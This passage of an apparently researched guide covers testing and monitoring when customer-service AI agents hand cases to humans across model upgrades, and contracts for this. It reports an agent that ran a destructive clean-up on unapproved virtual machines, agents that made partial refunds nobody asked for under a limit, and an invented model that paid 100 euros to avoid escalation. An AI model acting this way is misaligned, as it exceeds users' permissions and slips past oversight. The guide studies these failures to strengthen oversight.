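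Coding agents are harder to replay because they change files and call outside services. OpenAI had another model imitate the tools, using a copy of the original code and records of earlier tool calls. The replay predicted that Sol would more often take serious actions that users would object to, and OpenAI saw an increase of similar size when its own staff began using the model. In one case, a user had approved deleting three virtual machines. Sol couldn't find them, so it picked three others and ran a destructive clean-up on them without asking.

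This is good evidence that replays can predict the direction of a change, but replays miss rare behaviour. OpenAI doesn't expect to measure anything that occurs less than once in 200,000 messages. Forecasts are also hard to check if the method keeps changing. Williams and colleagues point out that a company can test a forecast by repeating the measurement after release. But OpenAI couldn't fairly check its earlier forecasts for GPT-5.5 because it had since changed the simulation. A company should freeze its replay software along with its harness.

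OpenAI's forecasts don't cover a particular shop's refund policy, so the shop has to replay its own conversations. It can give the new model a real conversation up to each of the agent's turns and record what it does next. This shows whether the new model would have handed the case to a human earlier or later than the old one did. Letting the new model continue past that turn works less well, because the customer's next message responds to what the old model wrote.

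Zhou also suggests a shadow deployment, in which the new model works alongside the live system on incoming cases and nobody acts on its output. The shadow deployment uses current records, which may no longer match an old conversation. For the limited release that follows, Zhou recommends setting the stopping criteria in advance.

Switching back to the old model needs a test too. In the search study, returning from Llama 3.1 to Llama 3 lost 21.8% of the judgements that the newer model had got right, over three times the loss from upgrading. If the company has rewritten its instructions for the new model, it needs to restore the old instructions along with the old model. Each customer should also stay with one model until their case is closed.

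### Finding the cause

An upgrade often changes several things at once. The new model may have a different default for reasoning effort, and somebody may have shortened the instructions because the provider recommended it. If handoff recall then falls, the cause could be the model, the reasoning effort or the instructions.

Han and colleagues nearly attributed a difference in their model's accuracy to the wrong cause, its output format. On 300 test cases with policies the model hadn't seen, it chose the right action 85.3% of the time when it wrote its decision as a JSON object and 70.7% when it picked a single token. But the JSON version had also reasoned before deciding, and the single-token version hadn't, so they tested JSON without reasoning and a single token with reasoning.

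| Output format | Without reasoning | With reasoning |
|---|---|---|
| JSON object | 70.7% | 85.3% |
| Single token | 70.7% | 88.0% |

The two formats scored the same without reasoning and 2.7 points apart with it. The gap is harder to interpret because the instructions for how to reason differed slightly between the two formats.

The refund company can do the same by starting from the old system and changing only the model, then only the reasoning effort, then only the instructions. It should also start from the new system and change each one back on its own. If recall falls only when the new model runs with the shorter instructions, the first set of tests will miss the problem, but the second will show that restoring either the old model or the old instructions fixes it. Each combination needs enough cases to rule out chance.

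The company can't isolate some causes. For example, it can't separate the effects of a provider's new weights from those of a change in the provider's serving software, but it can still test whether a repair works.

### Four kinds of repair

| Repair | What it takes | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| New instructions | An edit and a retest | Wording that works for one agent may do little for another |
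| Explicit costs | A price for each kind of error | Some models barely respond |
| Fine-tuning | Training examples and a model that the company can train | It may help only with the kinds of decision in the examples |
| A fixed rule in the harness | Code, and data that the code can check | It covers only the cases somebody foresaw |

Rewriting the instructions takes little work and can have a large effect. *HiL-Dynamics* (Trinh, Luu and colleagues, 2026) tested several commercial coding agents on the HIL-BENCH coding tasks, which have planted gaps. A task counted as solved if the agent succeeded in at least one of three attempts. With tuned instructions, OpenAI's Codex, running GPT-5.5, solved 53% of tasks, up from 7%. Anthropic's Claude Code, running Claude Opus 4.7, rose from 3% to only 15%.

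The two agents responded to different wording. Codex improved most when told that it had to ask questions or it would fail the task. Its average questions per attempt rose from 0.5 to 4.7, while Claude Code's rose by only 0.9. Claude Code responded better to a rule against skipping questions by inferring the answers from existing code. This rule raised its success rate by 22% in relative terms, or a few percentage points at most, but did not help Codex.

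The agents differed in both model and harness, so the comparison can't show which caused the difference. The tuned versions also had an extra tool for asking questions, so the wording may not account for all of the improvement. Even so, a company that changes both model and harness has little reason to expect its old fix to keep working. Even the improved Codex solved far fewer tasks than agents given all the facts at the start, which solved 80% to 90%. The agents were asking clarifying questions, and the same wording might not increase transfers to staff.

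The effect of explicit costs is just as unpredictable. In DosSantos DiSorbo and Ju's tests, explicit costs alone helped GPT-5-mini much more than Qwen3.5-9B.

Fine-tuning worked best in those tests, but Han and colleagues found that its benefits may not extend to other kinds of decision. They trained their assistant on pairs of cases that differed in one deciding fact, and compared it with a copy trained on the same amount of random company data. The training improved the choice between answering and calling a tool by 17.5 percentage points, and the choice between acting and asking for confirmation by 20.0. The choice between refusing and escalating, which the examples didn't cover, improved by 4.4 points, a difference that could easily be chance.

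The fine-tuned model's advantage also disappeared when the models could reason before deciding. With reasoning, it scored 86.9% overall and the other model scored 88.7%. Fine-tuning therefore makes most sense for an agent that has to answer quickly, and the company would have to repeat it for the next model.

With a fixed rule, the harness instead checks each action before it happens. Reddy, Challaram and Basu (2026), in *Reason Less, Verify More*, added four such checks to a simulated airline. One looks up the reservation before any cancellation and blocks cancellations that the policy forbids, including the half-flown trip. With the checks, GPT-4o-mini's success rate rose from 29.6% to 42.0% and GPT-5.2's rose from 61.2% to 71.6%, although the GPT-5.2 result is less certain.

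The cancellation check produced nearly all of GPT-4o-mini's gain and was right all 161 times it blocked something. Another of the four checks was right only 5% of the time, so fixed rules need testing as much as models do. A block also doesn't guarantee a handoff. The agent in this system receives the reason for the rejection and decides what to do next, so it could still refuse the customer and end the chat. To guarantee a handoff, the rule itself has to call the transfer tool.

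Software can draft the rules from a written policy, but somebody must check them. Yu, Kim and Choi (2026), in *NOMOS*, found that a model had turned "authenticate the user before any action" into a rule that blocked every tool, including the two that authenticate the user. Another draft rule required the customer's approval before the agent could look up a flight. Their automatic checks repaired or rejected 37% of the draft rules for an airline and 13% for a shop. They also replayed rules over recorded conversations and found one that would have blocked 95.9% of the relevant tool calls in tasks the agent had completed correctly.

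A rule can work as designed and still miss cases its author didn't foresee. *Progressive Skill Discovery as Access Control for Tool-Using LLM Agents* (2026) tested six models on a refund that exceeded a $500 limit and that the agent was supposed to escalate. The software enforced the limit in all ten runs for every model. Four models also behaved correctly every time, but Ministral 3 14B did so in seven runs and Qwen 3.5 122B in only one. Some of the failures were partial refunds that nobody had asked for, which the software allowed because they were under the limit.

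Fixed rules make sense for decisions reserved for humans when the software can recognise them from data in a record, such as a price, a flown segment or a fraud flag. No field records distress in a customer's message, so handing off those cases still depends on the model.

### A completed gate for the refund agent

The figures in this example are invented. The refund agent must hand over claims above 100 euros, reports of stolen cards and other decisions reserved for staff. Its regression suite has 600 must-hand-over cases, 200 of them reserved for staff, and 1,000 routine cases. The company allows recall to fall by at most two percentage points and needless handoffs to rise by at most four. The whole 95% interval for each change must stay within its limit.

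Of the 600 cases that should go to a human, two runs of the old model differed on seven. The second run missed four that the first had handed over, and handed over three that the first had missed. The new model missed 15 that the old model had handed over, and handed over 9 that the old model had missed. Recall fell from 93.3% to 92.3%. The drop was not statistically significant (p = 0.31), but the confidence interval was too wide for the new model to pass.

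Reading the flips revealed a more serious problem. In nine of the 15 lost cases, the new model paid exactly 100 euros on a claim above the limit and closed the case. The pattern held in reruns and after the company restored the old reasoning effort.

The existing rule blocked only payments above 100 euros, so it didn't catch partial refunds of 100 euros or less on items that cost more than that. The company added another rule. If the agent tries to refund any part of the price of an item that cost more than 100 euros, the harness blocks the payment and transfers the customer to a human. The company then repeated the tests.

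| Check | Limit | New model | New model with the added rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reserved decisions missed, of 200 | 0 | 9 | 0 |
| Change in recall, 95% interval (points) | Entirely above −2 | −2.6 to +0.6 | −0.8 to +1.8 |
| Change in needless handoffs, 95% interval (points) | Entirely below +4 | −2.9 to −0.3 | −1.6 to +1.2 |
| Transfers that reached a staff queue | All | All | All |
| Reserved decisions kept in a replay of 2,000 recent cases | 0 | Not run | 0 |
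| **Decision** | | **Blocked** | **Release to 5% of traffic** |

The rule raises needless handoffs from 44 to 58 of the 1,000 routine cases, because some customers want only 20 euros back for a scratch on an expensive item. That is still slightly below the old model's 60. The company wrote the rule after seeing the failures, so it also tested it on 50 new claims above the limit from its private reserve, and all of them reached staff.

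If the new model gets 5% of traffic for two weeks, at 1,000 cases a day, it handles 700 cases, and about 70 of them need a human. That is too few to detect a small fall in recall, but enough to expose a broken transfer tool or a common situation missing from the tests. Staff read every case the new model keeps. The company switches back to the old model and its old harness if staff find even one reserved decision among those cases, or if the handoff rate over the two weeks falls below 12% or rises above 17%. The company therefore has to finish the trial before the provider retires the old model.

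## Watching live cases for changes nobody announced

A release gate protects the company on the day it switches models. After that, the provider can still change how it serves the model, a colleague can edit the instructions, and customers can bring different problems. *Evaluation Blindness* (2026) warns that an unannounced change by the provider doesn't raise the error rate, so ordinary software alarms don't go off, and estimates that teams take anywhere from a day to several weeks to notice the change.

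### What to record for each case

| Record | Why it matters |
|---|---|
| The model name requested and the name in the response | An alias can start to point to a different model |
| The company hosting the model | Hosts add their own filters and settings |
| Harness version, including instructions and reasoning effort | A change here can look like a change of model |
| Case type, which the harness sets before the agent starts | The mix of cases affects the handoff rate |
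| Whether and when the agent handed over, and whether the case reached a queue | An announced transfer may never arrive |
| The reason for the handoff | The same total can hide different reasons |
| The outcome, including whether the customer came back within a week | Some missed handoffs return as new cases |

The model name in a response is only the provider's claim about which model produced it. *Silent Updates* (Abraham and Bucknall, 2026) examined nine providers. All nine offer versioned model names, but only two publish a central list of the dated version behind each alias, and none lets outsiders verify which system produced a response. The name `deepseek-chat` covered ten documented releases in nineteen months. The host also matters, because Microsoft's Azure service filters content by default in a way that OpenAI's own API doesn't.

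In *Escalation Rate Is the Eval Signal Your Offline Tests Missed*, Pan suggests four codes for why a case reached a human: policy required it, the agent tried and failed, the agent refused, or the customer gave up and reached a human some other way. Identifying the last group requires matching chats with phone and email records. Handoffs that policy requires should stay level across releases, so a drop in those needs attention first.

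If an AI grader assigns the codes, the log should also record the grader's version. *MOSS* (2026), a monitoring system for search and recommendations, stores the identity of its AI judge with every run because a provider can change the judge without notice.

### Reading the cases that the agent kept

Pan calls the handoff rate the most honest signal of what an agent can do. But the rate doesn't count cases the agent should have handed off and didn't, so someone also has to read a random sample of the cases the agent kept.

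Suppose an agent receives 2,000 cases a day and hands over 240, of which staff judge 180 necessary. A reviewer reads 50 of the kept cases each day and finds seven missed handoffs among 700 cases in two weeks. At that 1% rate, the agent misses about 18 handoffs a day among the 1,760 cases it keeps. Recall is therefore roughly 180 out of 198, or 91%. With only seven misses in the sample, the 95% interval for recall is wide, from about 83% to 95%.

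If the number of missed handoffs doubled and nothing else changed, the handoff rate would fall only from 12% to 11.1%. Reviewers can read extra cases with large payments or fraud flags, as long as they don't count them in the random sample.

Customer ratings are a poor substitute for this review. In the Alibaba experiment, customers rated only 17% of chats. They rated chats that the AI finished alone 0.86 points lower than comparable human chats, although customers the AI served were no more likely to come back with the same problem. Wang and colleagues attribute the gap to the AI's manner. Ratings are also unlikely to reveal a refund paid to a fraudster, who has no reason to complain.

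### A chart for sudden changes and a sum for slow ones

Even if nothing changes, the handoff rate varies from day to day. With a usual rate of 12% and 2,000 cases a day, its standard error is

$$\sqrt{\frac{0.12 \times 0.88}{2000}} \approx 0.73 \text{ percentage points}$$

A control chart plots the daily rate and raises an alarm when it moves more than three standard errors from the usual level, which here means below 9.8% or above 14.2%. Chance alone would cause about one false alarm a year, compared with about 18 for a daily test at the 0.05 level.

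Daily results vary more than the formula predicts, since Mondays and sale days bring different customers. The company should check the limits against its own history, and may need to compare each Monday with earlier Mondays.

The chart quickly catches a broken transfer tool, but it is slow to catch small changes. If the rate settles at 11%, it will take about 22 days on average to fall below the lower limit. A cumulative sum, or CUSUM, a method that E. S. Page published in 1954, is much faster because it adds up small shortfalls. To watch for a fall from 12% to 11%, the company subtracts each day's rate $x_t$ from the midpoint, 11.5%, and adds the result to a running total that can't drop below zero:

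$$S_t = \max(0,\; S_{t-1} + 11.5 - x_t)$$

It raises an alarm when the total exceeds 3.

| Day | Handoff rate | Added to the sum | Running total |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 11.4% | +0.1 | 0.1 |
| 2 | 10.9% | +0.6 | 0.7 |
| 3 | 11.6% | −0.1 | 0.6 |
| 4 | 10.7% | +0.8 | 1.4 |
| 5 | 10.8% | +0.7 | 2.1 |
| 6 | 11.2% | +0.3 | 2.4 |
| 7 | 10.5% | +1.0 | 3.4 (alarm) |

None of these days comes near the control chart's lower limit. With these settings, the sum takes about a week on average to detect a one-point fall and gives a false alarm about once every four years. A second sum can detect rises. Neither the chart nor the sums show why the rate changed.

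### When the customers change

Suppose the agent hands over 5% of simple cases and 40% of complex ones. If 80% of cases are simple, the handoff rate is 0.8 × 5% + 0.2 × 40%, or 12%. If the share of simple cases falls to 70%, the rate rises to 15.5%, well above the upper limit, even though the agent treats both kinds of case as before.

To adjust for this, the company applies the current handoff rate for each type of case to the original 80/20 mix. The last column of the table shows an agent that has also become less willing to hand over complex cases.

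| | Original mix | New mix, same agent | New mix, changed agent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Simple cases handed over | 80 of 1,600 | 70 of 1,400 | 70 of 1,400 |
| Complex cases handed over | 160 of 400 | 240 of 600 | 180 of 600 |
| Handoff rate | 12% | 15.5% | 12.5% |
| Adjusted to the original mix | 12% | 12% | 10% |

The unadjusted rate gives a false alarm in the second column and misses a real change in the third. With this many cases, the adjusted rate would normally vary by chance between about 10.2% and 13.8%, so the fall to 10% would show up on a chart of adjusted rates.

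The adjustment works only if the case types mean the same thing over time. If the agent's own model sorts the cases, a new version may sort them differently. Complex cases can also get harder without changing type.

Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026), the largest published record of when a live agent stops for a person, examined about 500,000 Claude Code sessions and found that the agent asked for clarification more than twice as often on the most complex tasks as on the simplest. A rise in questions could therefore come entirely from users bringing harder work.

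In a sample of 500,000 completed turns, Claude also classified why the agent had stopped:

| Reason for stopping | Share |
|---|---|
| To offer a choice between approaches | 35% |
| To gather diagnostic information or test results | 21% |
| To clarify a vague or incomplete request | 13% |
| To ask for missing credentials or access | 12% |
| To get approval before an action | 11% |

Offering a choice comes closest to a handoff, because the user makes the decision. Most of the others are clarifying questions, and the last is a confirmation request. Anthropic cautions that Claude may stop at the wrong moments or ask unnecessary questions, and that product features such as Plan Mode may affect how often it asks. The counts include no measure comparable to handoff recall.

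The same study measured how long Claude Code worked in each turn before finishing, asking a question or being interrupted. The longest turns, at the 99.9th percentile, grew from under 25 minutes in late September 2025 to over 45 minutes in early January 2026, while the median stayed around 45 seconds. The growth was smooth across model releases. Anthropic reasons that better models alone would have produced jumps, and suggests that users' growing trust, more ambitious tasks and product improvements also contributed. That is plausible, but averaging over seven days and a gradual move to each new model would also smooth out a jump. The longest turns shortened somewhat after mid-January as the number of users doubled, perhaps because the new users brought different work.

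### Running the same cases every day

Daily runs of the canary cases hold the customers fixed. A company can compare them with the adjusted live rate.

| Adjusted live rate | Canary results | Where to look first |
|---|---|---|
| Moves | Move | The model or the harness |
| Moves | Stay level | Customers, or a fault that the canary cases don't reach |
| Stays level | Move | Rare kinds of case, or changes that cancel out |

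Running the cases both through the live harness and directly on the model, with fixed instructions, helps separate those two causes. The company can then count the flips between today's run and a reference run, allowing for normal variation. The measure in *RADE* (2026) counts only changes in the type of outcome, such as from escalating to answering, so it would miss a refund agent that still pays but starts paying the wrong amount.

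Daily runs matter because a change can come and go. *Robustness of Chatbot LLM Judgments of Presidential Actions and Hypothetical Reforms* (2026) put the same questions to Claude Sonnet 5 every day for about a month from 13 September 2026. The model usually gave January 2026 as the end of its training data, but on 18–21 and 23–24 September it gave August. On those six days its comments were also about 16% longer, and it rated the reforms as having smaller effects. A weekly check on Tuesdays would have missed the change. The study suggests that Anthropic may have served a different model or configuration under the same name.

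The study's scores for presidents' actions hardly changed on those days. A change can therefore show up in one kind of answer and not another, so a company that cares about handoffs has to test them specifically.

A change can also be much larger. *LLM Spirals of Delusion* (2026) reran a test of how chatbots respond to users with delusional ideas. In August 2025, ChatGPT-5 showed about ten times as many negative behaviours as positive ones through the API. In October, it showed about ten times as many positive behaviours as negative ones. Results for ChatGPT-4o stayed roughly level, so the rerun itself is less likely to have caused the reversal.

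### Faults under an unchanged name

In August and early September 2025, three faults in Anthropic's servers made some of Claude's answers worse. According to The Decoder's *Anthropic explains recent Claude quality drop*, some requests went to the wrong servers, some outputs contained odd characters or broken code, and the system picked weaker responses too often. Willison (2025), in *Anthropic status*, quotes a notice that one fault affected "a small percentage" of Claude Sonnet 4 requests from 5 August to 4 September, with a greater impact from 29 August. At its peak, one fault affected 16% of Sonnet 4 requests. In *A Postmortem of Three Recent Issues* (2025), Anthropic blamed infrastructure bugs alone and said that it never lowers quality because of demand. It also admitted that it had taken too long to notice the faults.

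Anthropic reported on answer quality and didn't measure handoffs, so the episode is only indirect evidence. But a handoff depends on a tool call that the model writes, and a garbled call may never reach the queue. Suppose a fault blocks half the handoffs on the requests it affects. If it affects 16% of requests all day, the handoff rate falls from 12% to about 11%, which a cumulative sum should detect within about a week. If it affects 1%, the rate falls to 11.94%, too small a change for any chart to detect. Canary runs could easily miss the fault too, so it makes sense to spread them over the day and separate sessions.

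The Claude Code faults of March and April 2026 were also hard to find. Anthropic explains that the three changes reached different users at different times, so they looked like a general, inconsistent decline. Its tests didn't reproduce the problems at first. Two unrelated experiments made the memory bug harder for staff to notice, and the bug appeared only after an hour of inactivity. A few canary cases should therefore include a long pause, and all should run on the build that customers use.

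### Cheap alarms for a changed model

A company can also watch for changes in the model without testing handoffs. Chauvin, Le Merrer and colleagues (2025), in *Log Probability Tracking of LLM APIs*, sent models the letter "x" every hour and asked for one token (a word or part of a word) in reply. They recorded the probabilities the model gave to the most likely tokens, which vary slightly even when nothing changes, and compared each set of 24 samples with the next 24.

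The researchers found 37 suspected changes on 29 of 189 API endpoints over more than four months. None were on OpenAI's 19 endpoints, and 34 affected models with openly available weights. The researchers asked four providers about earlier suspected changes, but two didn't reply and two wouldn't give details, so most of the 37 remain unconfirmed. Hourly checks cost about $0.14 a year per endpoint at GPT-4.1 prices, but only 23% of the endpoints the researchers could reach on OpenRouter, a gateway to many providers, returned the probabilities the checks need.

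A later method, described in *Token-Efficient Change Detection in LLM APIs* (Chauvin, Lalanne and colleagues, 2026), needs only the text of the model's replies. It uses short prompts for which the model is almost equally likely to begin its reply with either of two words.

1. Send many short prompts three times each at the lowest temperature.
2. Keep a few that produce different first words, and sample each one 50 times as a reference.
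3. Send each of these prompts three more times every day.
4. Compare the words with the reference. Even a tiny change to the model can break the tie, so that one word disappears.

Over 23 days, this method flagged lasting changes on 8 of 53 endpoints. Together AI, which hosts models, confirmed one of them in its public changelog, which showed that it had redirected requests for a Mistral model to an entirely different model. This is probably the more useful method for companies whose provider returns no probabilities, although the researchers could find suitable prompts on only 78% of the endpoints they tried.

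*You've Changed* (2025) instead compares statistics of the text that a model produces at different times. If the comparison uses live replies, a change in customers could trigger an alert even if the model hasn't changed, so canary replies are a better source.

These alarms can't distinguish new weights from a harmless change of hardware, and they may miss a fault that affects only some requests. They are best used to decide when to run the full regression suite.

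### What a changed mix of handoffs means for staff

Pan observes that companies often treat the handoff rate as a staffing figure, so when it rises 30% they discuss hiring while the AI team sees nothing wrong. Companies can also miss a problem when the number of handoffs stays level but the cases that reach staff become harder to rescue.

The Alibaba experiment shows how much the kind of handoff can matter, although monitoring software or a supervisor, not the agent, triggered the takeovers. The table compares chats that began with the AI with similar chats that humans handled throughout. Wang and colleagues read their logarithmic estimates directly as percentages, but the table converts them.

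| What led to the takeover | Chat length | Customers who came back within a week | Rating, out of 5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Problem beyond the AI's ability | +21% | No detectable change | No detectable change |
| Customer frustrated or doubtful | +50% | +6.0 points | −0.93 |
| Supervisor's own judgement | +10% | −3.2 points (weak evidence) | −0.52 |
| No takeover | −48% | No detectable change | −0.86 |

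Human help took extra time but made up for the AI's technical limits. It didn't repair the chats with frustrated customers, and workers were also less active in those chats. They sent 8.9 messages on average after taking over, against 10.0 in the technical cases, and an AI grader judged them proactive in 44% of the chats, against 58%. Their empathy scores were about the same. Wang and colleagues suggest that workers try less hard when a chat already looks lost. That fits the data, but takeovers weren't assigned at random, and the frustrated customers may simply have had less to discuss.

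Suppose staff receive 240 handoffs a day, and a new model waits longer before handing cases over, so the number involving frustrated customers rises from 30 to 90. If the Alibaba figures carried over, total chat time would rise by only about 6%, and about four more customers a day would come back. The average rating for these cases would fall by about 0.23 points. A manager who looked only at workload would see little wrong, and hiring more people wouldn't help much if the agent still handed the cases over too late.

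It is harder to decide who should take these cases. Specialist supervisors might step in earlier, but they would spend their days with customers the AI had already annoyed and might lose touch with ordinary cases. At Alibaba, the same workers supervised the AI and handled other chats. Their ratings on the other chats rose by 0.09 points, apparently because the workers switched away from those chats less often.

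## Writing handoff behaviour into contracts

A company can freeze its harness, run a release gate and read the agent's logs only if it controls the agent. Many organisations buy a finished agent instead, usually under two agreements, one between the model provider and the firm that builds the agent, and another between the builder and the organisation that uses it. If a shop's refund agent starts to keep stolen-card cases instead of handing them to a human, the shop can complain only to the builder, and the provider may have promised the builder very little.

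### What the model provider promises

Providers mainly promise to keep a pinned version unchanged and to give notice before retiring it. The notice can be short, as in the policies of OpenAI, Anthropic (*Model deprecations*) and the hosting company DigitalOcean.

| Company | Minimum notice before retirement | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | Six months for generally available models, three for specialised variants, as little as two weeks for previews | Safety or compliance concerns can shorten it |
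| Anthropic | 60 days for publicly released models | Amazon Bedrock and the Google-managed service set their own dates |
| DigitalOcean | 14 days | |

On 14 October 2026, OpenAI gave three months' notice that it would shut down GPT-4o and GPT-4.1 on 14 January 2027. OpenAI gives no reason for the shorter notice period in its deprecation list. A customer on its community forum complained that the shutdown came "without required notice".

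The builder's contract adds little to these policies. In its May 2025 services agreement, OpenAI warrants that its services will match their documentation in all material respects. Its documentation for GPT-6 Astra describes snapshots as a way to keep behaviour consistent, but the only snapshot it lists is the undated `gpt-6-astra`. A builder could argue that an unannounced change breaks the warranty, but would probably struggle to win, because OpenAI also warns developers that outputs vary and promises nothing about handoffs.

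The same agreement requires OpenAI to notify customers if an update materially reduces what the service can do. The customer then has five business days to decide whether to leave. ConductAtlas, which archives companies' terms, found the same deadline in the version dated 1 January 2026. Five days is hardly enough to run a regression suite and review the cases that flipped. OpenAI might also see a model that completes more refunds without staff as an improvement, and so send no notice. Leaving can also be expensive, because any unpaid minimum commitment falls due at once unless the customer terminates "for cause". The 2025 text doesn't make clear whether leaving over an update counts.

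Anthropic's *Commercial Terms of Service* provide the service "as is" and make the customer responsible for judging where outputs need human review. They generally limit each party's liability to the fees of the previous 12 months. Anthropic may end the agreement on 30 days' notice, half the notice it gives before retiring a model.

Large buyers can get stronger terms. A version of Anthropic's *Commercial Terms of Service* for US government buyers adds a warranty that the services are "intended to operate in accordance with" the model cards, the documents that describe each model. That would be weak protection for a shop using a refund agent, since a model card doesn't cover the shop's refund rules.

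### What the builder can promise

Some software firms pass the uncertainty on to their customers. eFront, which sells training software, makes no representations about the safety or suitability of the AI it obtains from OpenAI, Amazon's Bedrock service and Stability AI. A shop that accepts such wording can't hold anyone responsible for the model.

But the builder chooses the model and the host, writes the instructions and can add fixed rules to the harness. It can't promise that the model will never change, but it can promise to test the agent and to send cases to staff when a test fails. Eight clauses are useful here.

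A clause that **names the model version** covers cases where the builder swaps models or an alias starts pointing to a different version. It should give the full pinned name and the host. Anthropic has deprecated most models about a year after release, so a three-year contract will probably last longer than the model it names. The clause also doesn't cover changes to the provider's serving software, which Anthropic calls the most likely cause when a stable model ID starts to behave differently.

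The contract should require retesting after changes to instructions, tools, reasoning effort, host or refund policy, and after unexplained alarms in live monitoring. Some changes are outside the builder's control. According to Anthropic, the version of its API dated 21 October 2026 rejects the temperature setting, so a builder that moves to it must drop a setting it may have tested with. If the clause covers only "material" changes, the builder will decide what is material. A builder could also split one large rewrite into many small edits, which is a reason to compare every version with a fixed baseline.

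**Advance notice with test access** gives the shop time to find a bad upgrade before customers do. It fails if the builder promises more notice than its host gives. For example, a builder can't give the shop 45 days' notice of a model's retirement if the host gives only 14. The shop also needs to test the complete agent, because testing the new model alone wouldn't reveal a broken transfer tool.

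With a **jointly held canary set**, the builder and the shop agree on test cases and labels in advance, so they can't argue later about what the agent should have done. The builder could tune the agent to pass those cases, so the shop should keep some of them private. The set should also be stored somewhere that neither side's supplier can shut down. OpenAI, for example, scheduled its own evaluation tool to shut down on 30 November 2026 and advised customers to move to another product.

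A contract can set separate limits on missed and needless handoffs, so that the builder can't offset missed fraud cases by transferring fewer customers who ask about returns. The agent could still meet both limits by paying a refund before transferring the customer, unless the contract defines a handoff by both what reaches the queue and what the agent has already done.

**A right to delay or reverse a change** protects the shop only while the old model exists. OpenAI may sell some developers dedicated capacity after a shutdown date, but it doesn't promise to. According to an answer on Microsoft Learn (2026), Azure customers can either stay on a version or upgrade automatically when it expires. Staying leads to errors once the version is gone, and upgrading automatically can put an untested model in front of the shop's customers. A builder might offer to repair the new model by fine-tuning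 it, but OpenAI will stop accepting new self-service fine-tuning jobs from existing customers on 6 January 2027.

**Access to logs.** The shop needs the logs of cases the agent kept, not just a dashboard of transfers. OpenAI lets developers attach their own identifier to each request, which helps its support team trace the request. Its `openai-version` response header gives the API version, not the model version, so a log that relies on it would miss a change of model. A minimum storage period is also worth specifying, because logs can disappear before a dispute starts.

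Without **remedies**, the builder loses little by ignoring the other clauses, although remedies don't themselves detect changes in handoff behaviour. Fee credits can be too small to matter, and the right to leave is little use if the shop has no other agent or staff ready.

### A sample clause

The following draft uses invented numbers and the test limits from the earlier release gate. A lawyer would need to adapt it.

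> 1. The agent runs on the model version, host, instructions and reasoning effort in Schedule A. The Supplier gives 45 days' written notice of any change, with access to the complete new version for testing.
> 2. The parties run the test set in Schedule B (600 must-hand-over cases, 200 of them reserved for staff, and 1,000 routine cases) before each change, and within five working days of the Customer reporting an unexplained change.
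> 3. A version passes if it hands over every reserved case and the 95% confidence intervals rule out a fall of more than 2 percentage points in handoff recall and a rise of more than 4 percentage points in needless handoffs, compared with the baseline in Schedule B.
> 4. A version that fails does not go live. If it is already live, the Supplier restores the last version that passed within one working day or, if it cannot, sends all cases of the affected types to the Customer's staff.
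> 5. From the Customer's report until a version passes, the Customer pays half the usual fee. The Supplier reviews the affected cases that the agent has kept since the last passed test. After 30 days without a pass, the Customer may end the contract without charge.

Suppose the agent runs on Claude Sonnet 4.5. Anthropic announced that model's retirement on 30 September 2026 and retired it on 30 November. The builder tells the shop on 5 October, so the earliest date for the switch is 19 November.

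In the first test, the new model misses 30 cases that the old one handed over and hands over 9 that the old one missed. Recall falls from 94.0% to 90.5%, and the interval for the change is −5.5 to −1.5 points, so the new version fails. The builder has about a month to fix it and test again before the planned switch. The old model remains available for 11 days after that date.

If the repair fails too, a retired model can't be restored under point 4, so the affected cases go to staff. Suppose that means 90 extra reviews a day at 5 euros each. The draft should include a term, currently missing, on who pays the resulting 450 euros a day.

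The silent change is harder to handle. Suppose the model name stays the same, but after eight days the shop's monitoring raises an alarm. The full test shows recall down from 94% to 84%, with 66 cases lost and 6 gained. The interval for the change runs from −12.7 to −7.3 points, so the agent clearly fails. The shop can't restore the version that passed, because it has the same name as the faulty one, so the cases again have to go to staff.

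With 1,000 cases a day, 100 of which need a human, the agent misses ten more handoffs a day than before. If each one costs 100 euros, the shop has lost 8,000 euros before it reports the problem. If the usual fee is 20,000 euros a month and the repair takes ten days, the fee reduction is worth about 3,300 euros. The review of kept cases may be worth more, since the shop might recover some of the payments.

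When the provider is at fault, a reasonable compromise is to drop the fee reduction but keep the transfers to staff, the review and the right to leave. The builder will object to the reduction, fairly, that it did nothing wrong and can't recover the money from a provider that sells its service "as is". But exempting provider faults from the whole clause would leave the shop with no protection against silent changes.

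The clause's test can also miss a fault that affects only a small share of requests, so the parties should rerun the cases that triggered the alarm and spread the test over several days.

### Why the overall handoff rate is a poor limit

A contract could simply require the agent to hand over between 12% and 17% of its cases. Suppose the announced upgrade also raises needless handoffs from 6.0% to 6.5% of routine cases. If 100 of every 1,000 cases must be handed over, the overall handoff rate rises from 14.8% to 14.9%. Both rates are within the range, so this contract would accept the upgrade that the sample clause blocked.

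The builder can also meet the limit in bad ways. An agent close to the 17% ceiling can stay below it by keeping fraud cases, and one close to the floor can stay above it by transferring people who only want a returns label. An honest builder could break the contract when thieves start using a batch of stolen cards and more customers need a human. A limit on the rate is useful for planning staff numbers or as an alarm that triggers the full test, but it shouldn't replace that test.

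### Paying for each resolved case

Some vendors charge only when the agent resolves a case. Intercom introduced this pricing for Fin, its customer-service agent, in 2023, at $0.99 per resolution, and kept the price into 2026. Intercom counts a case as resolved if the customer confirms that the answer helped, or leaves after the last answer without asking for more help. So a case can count as resolved when a customer gives up, or when a fraudster gets a refund and leaves.

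Suppose a vendor charges that price for every case the refund agent keeps. With 94% recall and 6% needless handoffs, the agent transfers 148 of every 1,000 cases, and the vendor earns nothing on them. The vendor could earn $53 more if the agent kept the 54 routine cases, which would also suit the shop, but it could earn $93 more if the agent kept the 94 cases that need a human. If recall falls to 84%, the vendor gains $9.90 per 1,000 cases while the shop loses about 1,000 euros.

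The vendor can fairly reply that the shop pays nothing when the agent visibly fails, whereas it would pay for failures too if it were charged per conversation. The shop may also write the handoff rules itself, and a vendor that ignores them risks losing a contract worth far more than $9.90. But even if the vendor intends no harm, engineers who choose between two models by resolution rate will tend to pick the one that keeps more cases.

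A refund for reopened cases weakens the incentive but doesn't reverse it. Let $\pi$ be the price, $r$ the chance that the customer comes back and the vendor loses its fee, $a$ the chance that an auditor reads the case, and $F$ the penalty for a missed handoff. Keeping a must-hand-over case earns the vendor, on average,

$$\pi(1-r) - aF$$

Without a penalty, keeping the case makes money on average unless every such customer returns. With a price of $0.99, a 30% chance of return and an audit of 2% of kept cases, keeping the case loses money on average only if the penalty exceeds 0.99 × 0.7 / 0.02, or about $35. The shop should draw the audit sample itself, and count customers who return by phone or email as well as those who reopen the chat.

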